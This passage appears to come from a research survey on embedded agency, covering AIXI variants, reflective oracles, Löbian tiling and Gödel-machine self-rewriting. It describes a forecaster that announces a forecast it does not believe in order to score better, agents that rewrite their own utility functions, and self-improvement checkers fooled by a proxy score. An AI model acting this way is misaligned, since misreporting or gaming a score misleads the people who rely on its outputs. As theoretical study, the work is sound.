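The network's 18 was no longer a belief, since the network itself expected 19. FixDT's first condition excludes such numbers. This condition makes sense even for an agent that cares about consequences, because an agent that adopts whichever *p* makes *f*(*p*) best is relying on *f*(*p*) to predict what will happen. For the purpose of choosing, *f*(*p*) is its belief, and *p* is only a signal it sends to the world. In the network's case, whether the signal works depends on whether viewers take the reported *p* at face value or see through it and respond to the forecast behind it.

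Rewarding accuracy does not ensure that a forecast matches the event's probability once the forecast is announced. Suppose an event has probability 0.6 − *v* when a forecaster announces *v*, for any *v* up to 0.6. The honest forecast is 0.3, because announcing it makes the probability 0.3, and its expected squared error is 0.21. If the forecaster announces 0.37, the probability drops to 0.23 and the expected error is 0.23 × 0.63<sup>2</sup> + 0.77 × 0.37<sup>2</sup>, or about 0.197. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy would therefore announce 0.37 while expecting 0.23, because making the event rarer makes it easier to predict.

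The handstand case is harder because the chosen belief is correct. A FixDT agent that wants to do a handstand becomes certain that it will, and it does. Carr would object that it had no evidence for this. Her agent starts with a credence of 0.5, based on what the teacher said, and learns nothing afterwards that favours success. Demski's FixDT agent has no credence about the handstand until it settles on a fixed point, because any starting credence would already have decided the outcome. Carr's objection therefore depends on a prior that FixDT agents don't have.

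This argument also seems to rule out ordinary changes of belief. When someone undecided between red and white wine decides on red, their probability that they will order red goes from about 0.5 to nearly 1, though they have learned nothing about the wine. Hájek, following Joyce, says that the decision supplies its own evidence. If that is acceptable for the wine, it is not clear why it would be unacceptable for a handstand that depends on confidence as reliably as ordering depends on intention.

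*On decision-prediction fixed points* suggests that for an agent with a good enough model of itself, predicting an action and deciding on it are the same thing. A reader objected that people can predict that they will stay in bed all morning and still wish that they wouldn't. Their belief is a fixed point, but not the one they would have chosen. Getting up may not be a fixed point for them at all, or it may be a repelling one, so that the slightest doubt that they will get up leads them to stay in bed.

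## Universal learning agents that include themselves in their model of the world

A FixDT agent starts with a function that describes how the world responds to its beliefs, and nobody has shown how it could reliably learn that function. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal learning agent, starts with almost no knowledge and learns how the world responds to its actions. But it treats itself as outside the world, so it never learns about itself. Several researchers have tried to include the agent in its own model of the world.

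### What AIXI can consider

AIXI and its world take turns. The agent takes an action *a*, and the world returns a percept *e*, which consists of an observation and a reward *r*. A hypothesis is a program that gives a probability to each possible next percept, given the action and the history *h* of everything so far. As in Solomonoff induction, shorter programs start with more weight, and programs that predict well gain weight. Let ξ(*e* | *h*, *a*) be the weighted average of their forecasts. AIXI takes the action with the highest value Q, where

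Q(*h*, *a*) = Σ<sub>e</sub> ξ(*e* | *h*, *a*) × [*r* + γ × max<sub>a′</sub> Q(*hae*, *a′*)].

Here γ is a discount factor below 1, and *hae* is the history with the new turn added. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action on the next turn, averaged over the possible percepts. AIXI calculates the value of that next action in the same way, and so on forever.

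A program can approximate the probabilities in each hypothesis, and their average ξ, from below. It can't do this for AIXI's choices. To choose, AIXI has to determine which of two values is larger, and a program that keeps raising its estimates of both can never rule out that the lower one will overtake the other. So no hypothesis describes a world that contains a second AIXI.

### The grain of truth problem

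This matters because AIXI's predictions are guaranteed to converge to the truth only if one of its hypotheses is true. Any positive starting weight on the true world is enough, though the guarantee covers only predictions about the results of actions AIXI actually takes. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer used this fact to prove that, in repeated games with known rules, play approaches a Nash equilibrium if each player gives some weight to the others' actual strategies and plays a best response to its own beliefs. They called that weight a grain of truth.

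Small sets of strategies can have this property, such as one that Leike and colleagues describe for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy in the set cooperates until a fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. The best response to any mixture of these strategies is to cooperate until the other player seems likely to defect soon, and then defect. This strategy is also in the set, so two such players can predict each other. But if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may no longer be in the set.

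*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains why adding the missing strategy doesn't help. If the second player adds the first player's best response to the strategies it considers, its beliefs change, and so does its own best response. The first player then has to add this new response, which changes the first player's beliefs, and so on. The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that already contains the best responses to mixtures of its members. This is a search for a fixed point, and for two decades game theorists mostly proved that various attempts to find one must fail.

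### A class that contains its own best responses

Leike and his co-authors solved the problem in 2016 with a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that consult it. Their class consists of every environment that a program with access to the oracle can compute, and the weighted average of the whole class is itself such an environment. The agent can choose the better of two actions by asking the oracle one question, as the game-playing agents did, so the best response is also a program with access to the oracle. A world that contains several of these agents therefore belongs to the class, and each agent can learn to predict the others.

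Leike and colleagues prove that agents who know the environment and one another's policies can all play optimally at once, even after histories that never occur. Agents that have to learn the environment may fail to play optimally even if they predict well. Suppose two agents play matching pennies without knowing the rules. The first repeatedly plays heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads. The first wins two rounds in three, but it could win every round by always playing heads, and the second could win every round by learning the first one's pattern. However, each agent may have started out nearly certain that departing from its routine would bring zero reward forever. In that case neither departs, so neither finds out that it is wrong, and their play never approaches equilibrium.

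In Thompson sampling, an agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current weights, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then draws again. If all the agents explore this way, the probability that each agent's policy is within a given margin of a best response approaches 1, however small the margin. This holds in every computable environment, with any number of agents. The result doesn't extend to situations that never arise, because the agents don't learn what would happen in them.

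The 2016 paper did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the game and choose best responses without extra exploration. Wyeth and colleagues, including two of the original authors, solved it in 2025. They found it surprising that such players can approach equilibria in which everyone randomises, since nothing in Bayesian reasoning tells a player to randomise. They also distinguished two versions of the property. The weaker version, which requires that a player never give probability 0 to something that has a positive chance of happening, is enough for a known repeated game. Their result for unknown games uses the stronger version, which requires the true environment to be one of the player's hypotheses.

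### Predicting the next action instead of planning it

AIXI plans its whole future at every turn, and then throws the plan away and starts again. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), define an agent called Self-AIXI that plans only its next action and predicts the rest. It has a second set of hypotheses, which are policies it might be following, and it reweights them according to how well they predict its actions. Let ζ be their weighted average. Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest value of

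Q(*h*, *a*) = Σ<sub>e</sub> ξ(*e* | *h*, *a*) × [*r* + γ × Σ<sub>a′</sub> ζ(*a′* | *hae*) Q(*hae*, *a′*)].

This formula differs from AIXI's only in that it averages over what the agent expects to do instead of maximising over what it could do.

An example from *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) shows the difference. An agent on an island wants to reach another island. It swims well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose staying is worth 0.5, arriving 1 and drowning 0, with no discounting.

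| Self-prediction of swimming after a jump | Value of jumping for Self-AIXI | Value of jumping for AIXI | Value of staying | Self-AIXI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.5 | jump |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | stay |

Suppose the 0.7 probability of swimming comes from two policies. One always swims and has weight 0.4, and the other swims half the time and has weight 0.6. The agent jumps. In the water it compares 1 with 0 and swims. The first policy gave swimming a higher probability than the second did, so its weight rises to 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. The next time the agent is on the shore, it gives swimming a probability of about 0.79.

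This gives the agent the benefit of planning without having to plan. At first it looks one step ahead. Once it has learned to predict that it will do so, its value estimates already include that step, so choosing the action with the highest estimate amounts to looking two steps ahead. Learning to predict this new behaviour extends it to three steps, and so on. In Catt and colleagues' experiments with simplified versions of both agents, self-prediction beat planning in three environments and matched it in the other two.

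### When self-prediction catches up with planning

With a self-prediction of 0.4, the agent stays on the island. Staying is no evidence about what it would do in the water, so it may stay for ever. Catt and his co-authors prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance converges to AIXI's, judged by the agent's beliefs about the environment, on three conditions:

1. The true environment is among the environments it considers.
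2. Its own policy is among the policies it considers.
3. It is "sensible off-policy".

The third condition concerns the agent's shortfall, the gap between the best value it could get and the value it would get by acting as it predicts. From some time on, the average shortfall after the worst possible next action must be at most 1 + α times the average shortfall after the agent's own next action, where 1 + α is less than 1/γ. If γ is 0.9, 1 + α must be less than about 1.11. On the island, the agent's own next action is to stay, which leaves no shortfall. Jumping leaves a shortfall of 0.6, because the agent could get 1 and expects 0.4. The condition fails because 0.6 is greater than any multiple of 0.

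The 2023 paper gives no class of policies that meets the second condition, but Wyeth and colleagues showed that reflective oracles provide one. The third condition is more doubtful. Catt and his co-authors conjectured that it holds except in exotic cases, but Wyeth objects that the condition nearly assumes the conclusion, since on the island it amounts to knowing that you will swim if you jump. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* reports that the condition fails for Solomonoff-style mixtures, the natural choice for a universal agent. That paper avoids the condition by letting the agent plan several steps before it relies on self-prediction and letting the number of steps grow without limit, though two are enough on the island.

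The 2023 paper also proves two theorems about performance in the true environment. Under the first, Self-AIXI does as well as AIXI if its predictions also become accurate for the course that AIXI would have taken. Under the second, Self-AIXI learns to act optimally in every environment in the class if some sequence of policies does, provided that it never expects to do worse than those policies by more than a shrinking margin. The paper gives no interesting case in which all the assumptions of the second theorem hold. Wyeth tried to replace the condition about the shrinking margin with a simpler one, that the agent is nearly certain it will go on choosing by its own rule. He has since marked the proof as broken, because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take.

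However, an agent is sometimes right to doubt its own future actions. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn that it misbehaves there, and stay out. A rule that simply trusts the agent's plans would treat the robot's well-supported doubts the same as the swimmer's baseless ones.

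### An action as evidence or as an intervention

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. It uses percepts to update the weights of environments and actions to update the weights of policies. Its choice is therefore never evidence about the rest of the world, and it acts towards other agents as if it were intervening from outside.

The agent's choice can still be evidence about its own future actions. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to be following a policy that gambles every day or one that never gambles. If it updates on today's action before calculating that action's value, gambling today implies gambling every day, so the value includes all the later gambles. If it doesn't update first, it gives each later gamble a probability of one half, whatever it does today. According to Wyeth, the 2023 paper is inconsistent about whether the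 agent updates first, but the intended reading seems to be that it does.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* removes the separation. Its agents predict actions and percepts with a single set of hypotheses called universes. A universe λ gives probabilities for the agent's actions as well as for what the world does in return. When the agent considers an action, it first reweights the universes by how strongly each one predicted that action:

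*w*(λ | *h*, *a*) = *w*(λ | *h*) × λ(*a* | *h*) / ρ(*a* | *h*),

where ρ is the weighted average of all the universes. It then uses the new weights to predict the next percept. An agent that treated its action as an intervention would use the old weights, *w*(λ | *h*), instead.

For example, suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Suppose also that there are two equally likely universes. In the first, each player independently cooperates with probability 0.9, and in the second, with probability 0.1.

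| | Probability that the other cooperates, if the agent cooperates | The same, if the agent defects | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action as evidence | 0.82 | 0.18 | 1.64 | 1.36 |
| Action as intervention | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

If the agent cooperates, the first universe becomes 90% likely, so the other player cooperates with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The two agents have the same hypotheses, starting weights and payoffs, but one cooperates and the other defects.

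The link between the two moves comes from the agent's uncertainty about which universe it is in, since neither universe contains such a link. The link can disappear as the agent learns. If the agent became certain it was in the first universe, it would expect the other player to cooperate 90% of the time regardless of its own move, so it would defect.

Wyeth argues that the choice between joint and separate beliefs matters less than it seems. With a reflective oracle, each kind of belief gives every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other kind gives it. An agent with separate beliefs can therefore learn that it is part of the world, and one with joint beliefs can learn that it isn't. But this result applies only to the course the agent actually takes. In the prisoner's dilemma, the decision also depends on what would follow from the move the agent doesn't make,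 and a difference in starting beliefs about that may never disappear.

### Agents that resemble one another

In a Nash equilibrium, a player who considers a different move assumes that everyone else's policy stays the same. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* defines two kinds of equilibrium without that assumption. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response to its own joint predictions, and those predictions are correct about what actually happens. In an embedded equilibrium, the agents also agree on what would follow from moves that nobody makes. They work out these consequences from a shared distribution over the permitted universes, which might be only those where both players run the same program.

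Suppose each of two identical agents gives probability 1 − ε to mutual cooperation and ε to mutual defection, where ε shrinks to zero. Each agent then expects its twin to make the same choice, even when it defects, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an embedded equilibrium, though not a Nash equilibrium. Two FairBots also cooperated, but they had to read each other's source code, while these agents need only a predictor that models them as alike.

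The agents can also learn this by playing. Suppose two of them play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, caring only about the current round. Each starts with probability α that the other is an exact copy, and otherwise thinks that the other's policy is an independent random draw. Let *m*<sub>k</sub> be the probability that a randomly drawn policy defects in the first *k* rounds when its opponent does too. After *k* rounds of mutual defection, the probability that the other is a copy has risen to

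α / (α + (1 − α) *m*<sub>k</sub>),

because two unrelated players would need a coincidence to match each other for so long. With these payoffs, an agent cooperates once this probability exceeds 1/2.

For instance, suppose α is 0.1 and 5% of random policies always defect, while the others defect with probability 1/2 in each round. Then *m*<sub>4</sub> is 0.05 + 0.95/16, or about 0.109, and the probability of a copy is just over 0.5. Both agents defect four times and then cooperate for ever. If 20% of random policies always defected, the probability of a copy would never exceed 0.36, and both agents would defect for ever. Since every policy in this example is deterministic, the link between the agents' moves doesn't disappear with learning. An unexpected defection rules out every universe the agent had believed in, and most of the remaining weight is on universes where its copy defects too.

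The paper proves that in repeated games such agents come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent's predictor must give some weight to the true universe and a positive probability to every finite history, so that the agent never has to condition on an event of probability 0. If all the agents use the same predictor, their play also comes close to the play in an approximate embedded equilibrium.

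The paper meets the first requirement for a large class of universes by using either a reflective oracle or a new device, the reflective universal inductor. The inductor answers questions about the forecasts of a single universal predictor, which averages over programs that may also consult the inductor. Unlike a reflective oracle, the inductor leaves out the probability that a program never halts. However, all agents that use it must share one prior, and they can ask it only a limited number of questions per action, so they can't plan over an infinite future.

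### How much the prior decides

In the repeated game, α determined whether the agents cooperated forever or defected forever. The argument for a high α is that a universe with two copies of one program has a shorter description than a universe with two unrelated programs of similar length. The paper proves that a Solomonoff prior always links an agent's policy to its environment to some degree, but not that the link is strong enough in any particular game, where the outcome depends on the numbers.

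An agent without joint beliefs can reach the same cooperation by mistake. If it gives weight α to a world in which the other player's move is a direct copy of its own, it behaves almost exactly like the agents above, but it thinks its cooperation causes the other player's. When agents have to learn the rules as well as each other's behaviour, the two subjective kinds of equilibrium become mathematically the same, and both are very weak requirements. For any environment and any deterministic policies, however foolish, there are beliefs that make those policies a subjective equilibrium, such as the belief that every other action leads to disaster. Joint prediction does not correct such beliefs, so these agents still need to explore.

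A universal agent's values also depend on how it interprets hypotheses whose probabilities add up to less than 1. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give an example with two actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but half the probability is missing each time the agent takes it. Rewards on turn *t* have weight 2<sup>−*t*</sup>. If the missing probability is the chance that the agent dies before it receives the reward, always taking action 2 is worth 2/3, and always taking action 1 is worth 1. But the missing half might only mean that the hypothesis makes no prediction. An agent that rescaled the remaining half to 1 would value always taking action 2 at 2 and prefer it. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability usually means death.

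All these agents also have unlimited computing power. Wyeth no longer thinks that the theory of AIXI can directly explain how an agent should use limited resources, because an agent that can compute everything has no reason to use a calculator or write down an intermediate result. He sees reflective oracles as a reasonable model of agents that reason about others of similar or lower intelligence. But any agent inside a world with limited computing power must itself be limited, so the theory may not describe any agent that could exist. One could treat the theory as describing the limit of ever larger agents in ever larger worlds, but that limit might depend on how fast the agent's computing power grows compared with the world's.

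## Trusting one's own later reasoning

An agent with limited computing power leaves most of its thinking for later. When it decides whether to keep running, or whether to build a successor, it has to estimate the value of choices it hasn't worked out yet. If it could work them all out now, it would have little use for the later agent. In a 2015 MIRI report, Fallenstein and Soares called this problem Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued that nobody can predict exactly what a smarter mind will do.

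In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) define one agent as trusting another if it would not want to alter the other, given the chance. The two agents may be the same program at different times. A set of properties "tiles" if each version of an agent trusts the next to keep those properties, so that they repeat over time like tiles across a floor.

### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this question in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Their agent has a goal G and a theory T, and it takes an action only if it has proved in T that the action leads to G. (The rule compares no options, which is why Fallenstein found it immune to the five-and-ten problem.)

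Suppose the agent can build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. The agent would like to reason as follows.

1. The successor will take an action *b* only if T proves that *b* leads to G.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore, whatever the successor does will lead to G.

T can't supply line 2. By Löb's theorem, T proves "if S is provable, then S" only when it also proves S. The agent can therefore use line 2 for an action *b* only if T already proves that *b* leads to G. To approve the successor, the agent would have to find such a proof for every action the successor might take, which is the work it wanted to leave to the successor. The same obstacle arises if the agent builds no successor and keeps running, because its later version will also act on proofs in T.

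### Two partial solutions

An agent can trust the proofs of a successor that uses a suitably weaker theory. Let T<sub>0</sub> be Peano arithmetic, and let T<sub>1</sub> be Peano arithmetic plus "if T<sub>0</sub> proves S, then S" for every sentence S. T<sub>2</sub> extends T<sub>1</sub> in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses T<sub>100</sub> can approve a successor that uses T<sub>99</sub>, which can approve one that uses T<sub>98</sub>. After a hundred generations the agent uses plain Peano arithmetic and can't approve a successor that does the same. The designer has to fix the number of generations in advance, and each agent can prove less than the one that built it.

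Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also describe a method called parametric polymorphism, which lets every generation use the same theory. It adds to Peano arithmetic a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number, and an axiom for each formula φ:

if κ > 0 and this theory proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

The theory is sound whatever number κ stands for, by induction on κ. If κ is 0, the new axioms are vacuously true. If the theorems are true when κ is n, then the axioms are true when κ is n + 1, and so are the theorems.

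Now suppose the goal is "no disaster in the next κ days" and doing nothing is harmless. The successor starts tomorrow and acts only if it proves that its action leads to no disaster in the κ days from then on. By the axiom, if κ is above 0, the action leads to no disaster for at least κ − 1 days. If today is also safe, that makes κ days. If κ is 0, the goal covers no days, so it is met automatically. The agent can therefore approve a successor with exactly its own theory, and that successor can approve another in the same way.

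The goal has to mention κ in this way. For a goal that doesn't, such as "someone eventually presses the button", the case κ = 0 is no longer trivial, and the axiom doesn't help with it. Yudkowsky's procrastination paradox suggests that this restriction is hard to avoid. In the paradox, an agent trusts its later selves completely, and each day it can press the button or leave it to the next day's agent. It reasons that tomorrow's agent will act only on a proof that someone will press the button, so it can safely leave the button alone. Tomorrow's agent reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button, even though each agent has proved that someone will.

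### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine applies proof to every part of an agent's own software. *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009) describes a machine that starts with an ordinary program for dealing with its environment and another that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial software, the resources each computation uses, the rewards, and whatever the designer knows about the environment.

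The proof searcher generates rewriting programs, each paired with a proof. When it finds a proof that running the paired program now would bring higher expected utility than leaving the software as it is, the machine runs that program. The program may replace anything, including the proof searcher.

"Leaving the software as it is" includes continuing to search for rewrites. Suppose a rewrite would raise the reward from 1 to 2 a day for the remaining 100 days, but would also delete the proof searcher. Without that rewrite, the machine would find one worth 5 a day after 10 days. The first rewrite is worth 200 and waiting is worth 10 × 1 + 90 × 5 = 460, so the machine can't prove from sound axioms that the first rewrite is better. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, relative to its axioms and resources.

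The machine must ignore every improvement whose value it can't prove, either because its axioms are too weak or because the proof is too long for it to find. The Löbian obstacle makes some attractive rewrites hard to approve. If the new software will go on rewriting itself by proofs from the same axioms, the machine has to show that those later rewrites will be good, without knowing what they are. Assuming that whatever its axioms prove is true would help, but the axioms can't prove that assumption.

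Better axioms would not remove the problem. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that a checker which approves only rewrites with valid proofs must miss infinitely many real improvements. Suppose a program scores 1 if it halts and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and scores 0 otherwise. Replacing an old program with a new one that certainly scores 1 is an improvement exactly when the old program scores 0. A program can list every replacement the checker could ever approve by going through all proofs. But no program can list all the programs that score 0, because some of them run forever and no program can confirm this in every case. If the checker missed only finitely many improvements, adding those to its list by hand would give a complete list of the programs that score 0, which is impossible.

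### Rewriting one's own goals

A rewrite can also change the agent's utility function. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Tom Everitt, Daniel Filan, Mayank Daswani and Marcus Hutter gave each action two parts, one that affects the world and one that sets the agent's next policy or utility function. They found that the result depends on how the agent values its future.

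Suppose an agent values money and takes either a $5 or a $10 bill every day. It can rewrite itself to value each $5 bill at 100 and everything else at 0.

- A hedonistic agent scores the future by whatever utility function it will have then. It accepts the rewrite, because it expects a score of 100 a day.
- An ignorant agent scores the future by its present utility function, but calculates as if it will go on choosing by that function after the rewrite. It expects $10 a day either way, so it may accept the rewrite by accident.
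- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but takes into account what the rewritten agent would do. It foresees that the rewritten agent would take the $5, and refuses.

Everitt and his co-authors prove that if an optimal realistic agent rewrites itself, every action it takes afterwards is still optimal by its original utility function. For instance, it might switch to different code that also takes the $10. The theorem assumes that the agent's beliefs and utility depend only on the part of each action that affects the world. This assumption fails if a predictor rewards the agent for having a particular program.

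The theorem also assumes that the agent can calculate what every possible rewrite would lead it to do. As Moser and colleagues point out, it takes the evaluation of outcomes as given. So it explains why an agent might want to keep its goals, but not how an agent could trust reasoning it can't yet carry out.

### What probabilities change

An agent that acts on proofs has to be certain that its later self will be right, but an agent that uses probabilities can trust its later self to a degree. Löb's theorem does not rule out this partial trust, because the theorem's natural counterpart for probabilities is false, as shown in the section on self-referential probabilities.

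Logical inductors come to trust theories in this way. As we saw, an inductor over Peano arithmetic comes to believe that no proof of any computable length in the theory reaches a contradiction. Garrabrant and colleagues extend this to every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, including theories stronger than the one the inductor works in. If set theory is consistent, an inductor that works in Peano arithmetic therefore becomes nearly certain by day *n* that no proof of up to 10<sup>*n*</sup> symbols in set theory reaches a contradiction. For each *n* a finite check would confirm this, so Peano arithmetic can prove it, and the inductor learns the pattern long before its theorem prover could finish the check.

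A consistent theory can still prove false statements. For example, Peano arithmetic plus the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" is consistent, but that axiom is false. However, if a consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic proves that a program never takes a certain step, then the program never takes it. If the program did, a record of its run up to that step would give a proof in the theory that it did, and the theory would be inconsistent.

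An agent also needs to trust its own later probabilities. According to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a good reasoner thinking about a hard problem expects its later beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones. Logical inductors satisfy a version of this. Roughly, an inductor now gives a sentence φ a probability of about 95% or more, conditional on its probability for φ being above 95% on some chosen later day, even if it does not know what will have raised that probability.

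A trader could profit from an inductor that lacked this trust. Let C be the sentence "the later price of φ is above 95 cents". Suppose that today C costs 50 cents and "φ and C" costs 40 cents, so the probability of φ given C is only 80%. The trader buys one share of "φ and C" and sells 0.95 shares of C, which leaves it with 7.5 cents. If C is false, all these shares are worthless and the trader keeps the 7.5 cents. If C is true, the trader later sells one share of φ for more than 95 cents, which covers the 95 cents it owes on C. Its share of "φ and C" now pays exactly when φ does, so it cancels the share of φ that the trader sold, and the trader is left with more than 7.5 cents.

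An exception is a sentence L that is true if and only if its own later price is below 95 cents. If the later price is above 95 cents, L is false, so the probability of L given a high later price should be 0. The inductor is right not to defer to its later self here, and the trader can't exploit this. The later price will be extremely close to 95 cents, and because a trader's trades must vary continuously with the price, the trader can't sell a whole share at 95.001 cents and nothing at 95. It sells only a small fraction of a share of L, which doesn't cover its debt on C.

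The exact theorem therefore replaces the condition C with a weight *w*. The weight is 0 if the later price is 95 cents or less, 1 if the price is at least δ above that, and rises steadily in between. Count φ as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Then, with an error that shrinks to zero as the days go on,

E(φ × *w*) ≥ 0.95 × E(*w*),

where E is the inductor's expected value today. For L, the left side is 0, because *w* is positive only when L is false. The right side also approaches 0. If δ is one cent and the later price is 95.001 cents, for example, *w* is only 0.001. As with the ticket machine that reads *v* slightly imprecisely, the contradiction disappears because nothing depends on the exact side of the threshold.

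With this sort of trust, an agent can judge that thinking for longer is worthwhile. Suppose it can take a sure 0.6 or a bet that pays 1 if a particular binary digit of π is 1 and 0 otherwise. It now gives the digit probability 1/2 of being 1, and expects that by tomorrow this probability will be either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chance. If it waits, it will bet in the first case and take the 0.6 in the second, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75, compared with 0.6 for choosing now. The agent can calculate this without knowing any step of tomorrow's reasoning, but it has to assume that it will choose well tomorrow.

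### Leaving a choice to one's later self

Some agents have reason to expect their later selves to choose badly by their present standards. In a problem called counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. An agent that updates on the coin refuses to pay after seeing heads, because paying would then only lose it $10. Before the toss, the same agent would therefore want to rewrite itself so that it pays on heads.

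An agent that follows updateless decision theory avoids this conflict because it keeps using the probabilities it had before the toss. Demski and colleagues first prove a tiling theorem for the version in which the agent chooses its whole policy at once. For any policy that involves rewriting the agent, another policy leads to the same actions without the rewrite. If utility depends only on how the agent acts, the two policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers the rewrite. But an agent that settles everything in one calculation leaves no choices to a later self, so we learn little about trust from the theorem.

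In an earlier version of the theory, the agent chooses one response at a time and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must choose a red or green button twice, and its memory of the first choice is erased before the second. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance it chose red the first time, red has an expected value of $4 and green $2. It may therefore choose red, and would do better if it could rewrite itself to choose green both times.

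Demski and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption, and consider only rewrites that fix a single later choice. The argument then runs as follows.

1. Fixing a later choice today is worth the same as making that choice later without the rewrite.
2. This is worth no more than the best combination of a choice today and a choice later.
3. The agent expects "whichever later choice scores highest" to be worth at least the highest score.
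4. The agent knows that its later self will take the choice that scores highest, and that this choice belongs to the best combination.
5. Therefore, leaving the later choice open is worth at least as much as fixing it.

The third line is a strong assumption, even though it doesn't require the agent to know what its later self will choose. Suppose two later choices have scores of 5 and 7, but the agent values "whichever scores highest" at only 6. By its own estimate, it would then gain 1 by committing to the second choice today. Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and admit that it nearly defeats the purpose of the theorem.

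Daily Alignment's *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* considers the case where the third line holds only approximately. If the agent undervalues its later choice by at most ε, it prefers rewriting that choice to leaving it alone by at most ε. Since the error stays the same size throughout the argument, an agent that learns must bring it down to zero for all the later choices it could rewrite.

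Logical induction might supply the self-knowledge this requires, but an updateless agent would then have to act on the inductor's early prices, which can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues want the agent to use what it has worked out since then, unless it has a reason not to. Their example is a counterfactual mugging with a biased coin, in which the agent first sees some practice tosses. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after those same tosses, the agent should learn from them and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them. Nobody has yet built a logical inductor that makes this distinction for the results of its own calculations.

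### What no automatic check can guarantee

An agent could also submit each proposed rewrite to a separate program, a checker, for approval. Moser and colleagues prove that no checker that always halts can approve every improvement and nothing else. They use the same argument that ruled out a perfect predictor of programs. Suppose the current program outputs 0, and outputting 1 would score higher. The proposed replacement can run the checker on itself, then output 1 if the checker rejects it and 0 if the checker approves it. The checker therefore either rejects an improvement or approves a replacement that is no better. The proof works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour, provided that some programs score higher than others.

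A program can't always do the easier task of finding one improvement in a list of proposals that contains one, even if it can read the code that produces the list. The list can include a proposal that is bad if the program selects it and good if it doesn't. Letting the program toss coins and err up to a third of the time doesn't help, because a program without coin tosses could follow every sequence of tosses and take the majority answer. Such a proposal still exists if the program's code is kept secret, but it is harder to construct.

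These results rule out a checker that is right about all programs, but not one that never approves a bad rewrite. A checker that refuses every rewrite is safe in this sense. One that requires proofs is more useful and equally safe, if its axioms are sound. The theorems also don't cover a checker that consults a person, and they don't imply that agents can't improve themselves.

If the score counts only what a program does within a fixed number of steps, a checker can run each proposal on a finite list for that many steps. A replacement that ran this checker first would exceed the limit, so it could not score. The checker's approvals are then correct for the limited score, but the real score may be falling. Moser and colleagues construct a series of programs that get faster at some tasks while failing at others. With six tasks, the series looks like this.

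| Version | Correct within the time limit | Correct but too slow | Wrong | Limited score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The checker approves every step. No program here refers to itself or is designed to deceive the checker, and an occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

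Scores can also mislead about which version to build on. Wang, Piękos and colleagues, in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, study coding agents that edit their own code. Earlier systems of this kind kept extending the versions that did best on a programming benchmark, but a version's score was a poor guide to how much further it could improve. Wang and colleagues therefore judge a version by the results of its descendants.

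An agent may also rewrite its checker and the part of itself that proposes rewrites. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, proves that these rewrites don't enlarge the set of questions the agent can decide, because a single fixed program could simulate the agent through all its revisions. Even if the agent can consult some source of answers, it can't decide in general which programs with access to that source will halt. The theorem doesn't limit the agent's speed or the number of useful improvements it can make. For example, an agent that stores more and more answers in a table can keep getting faster forever without becoming able to decide any new questions.

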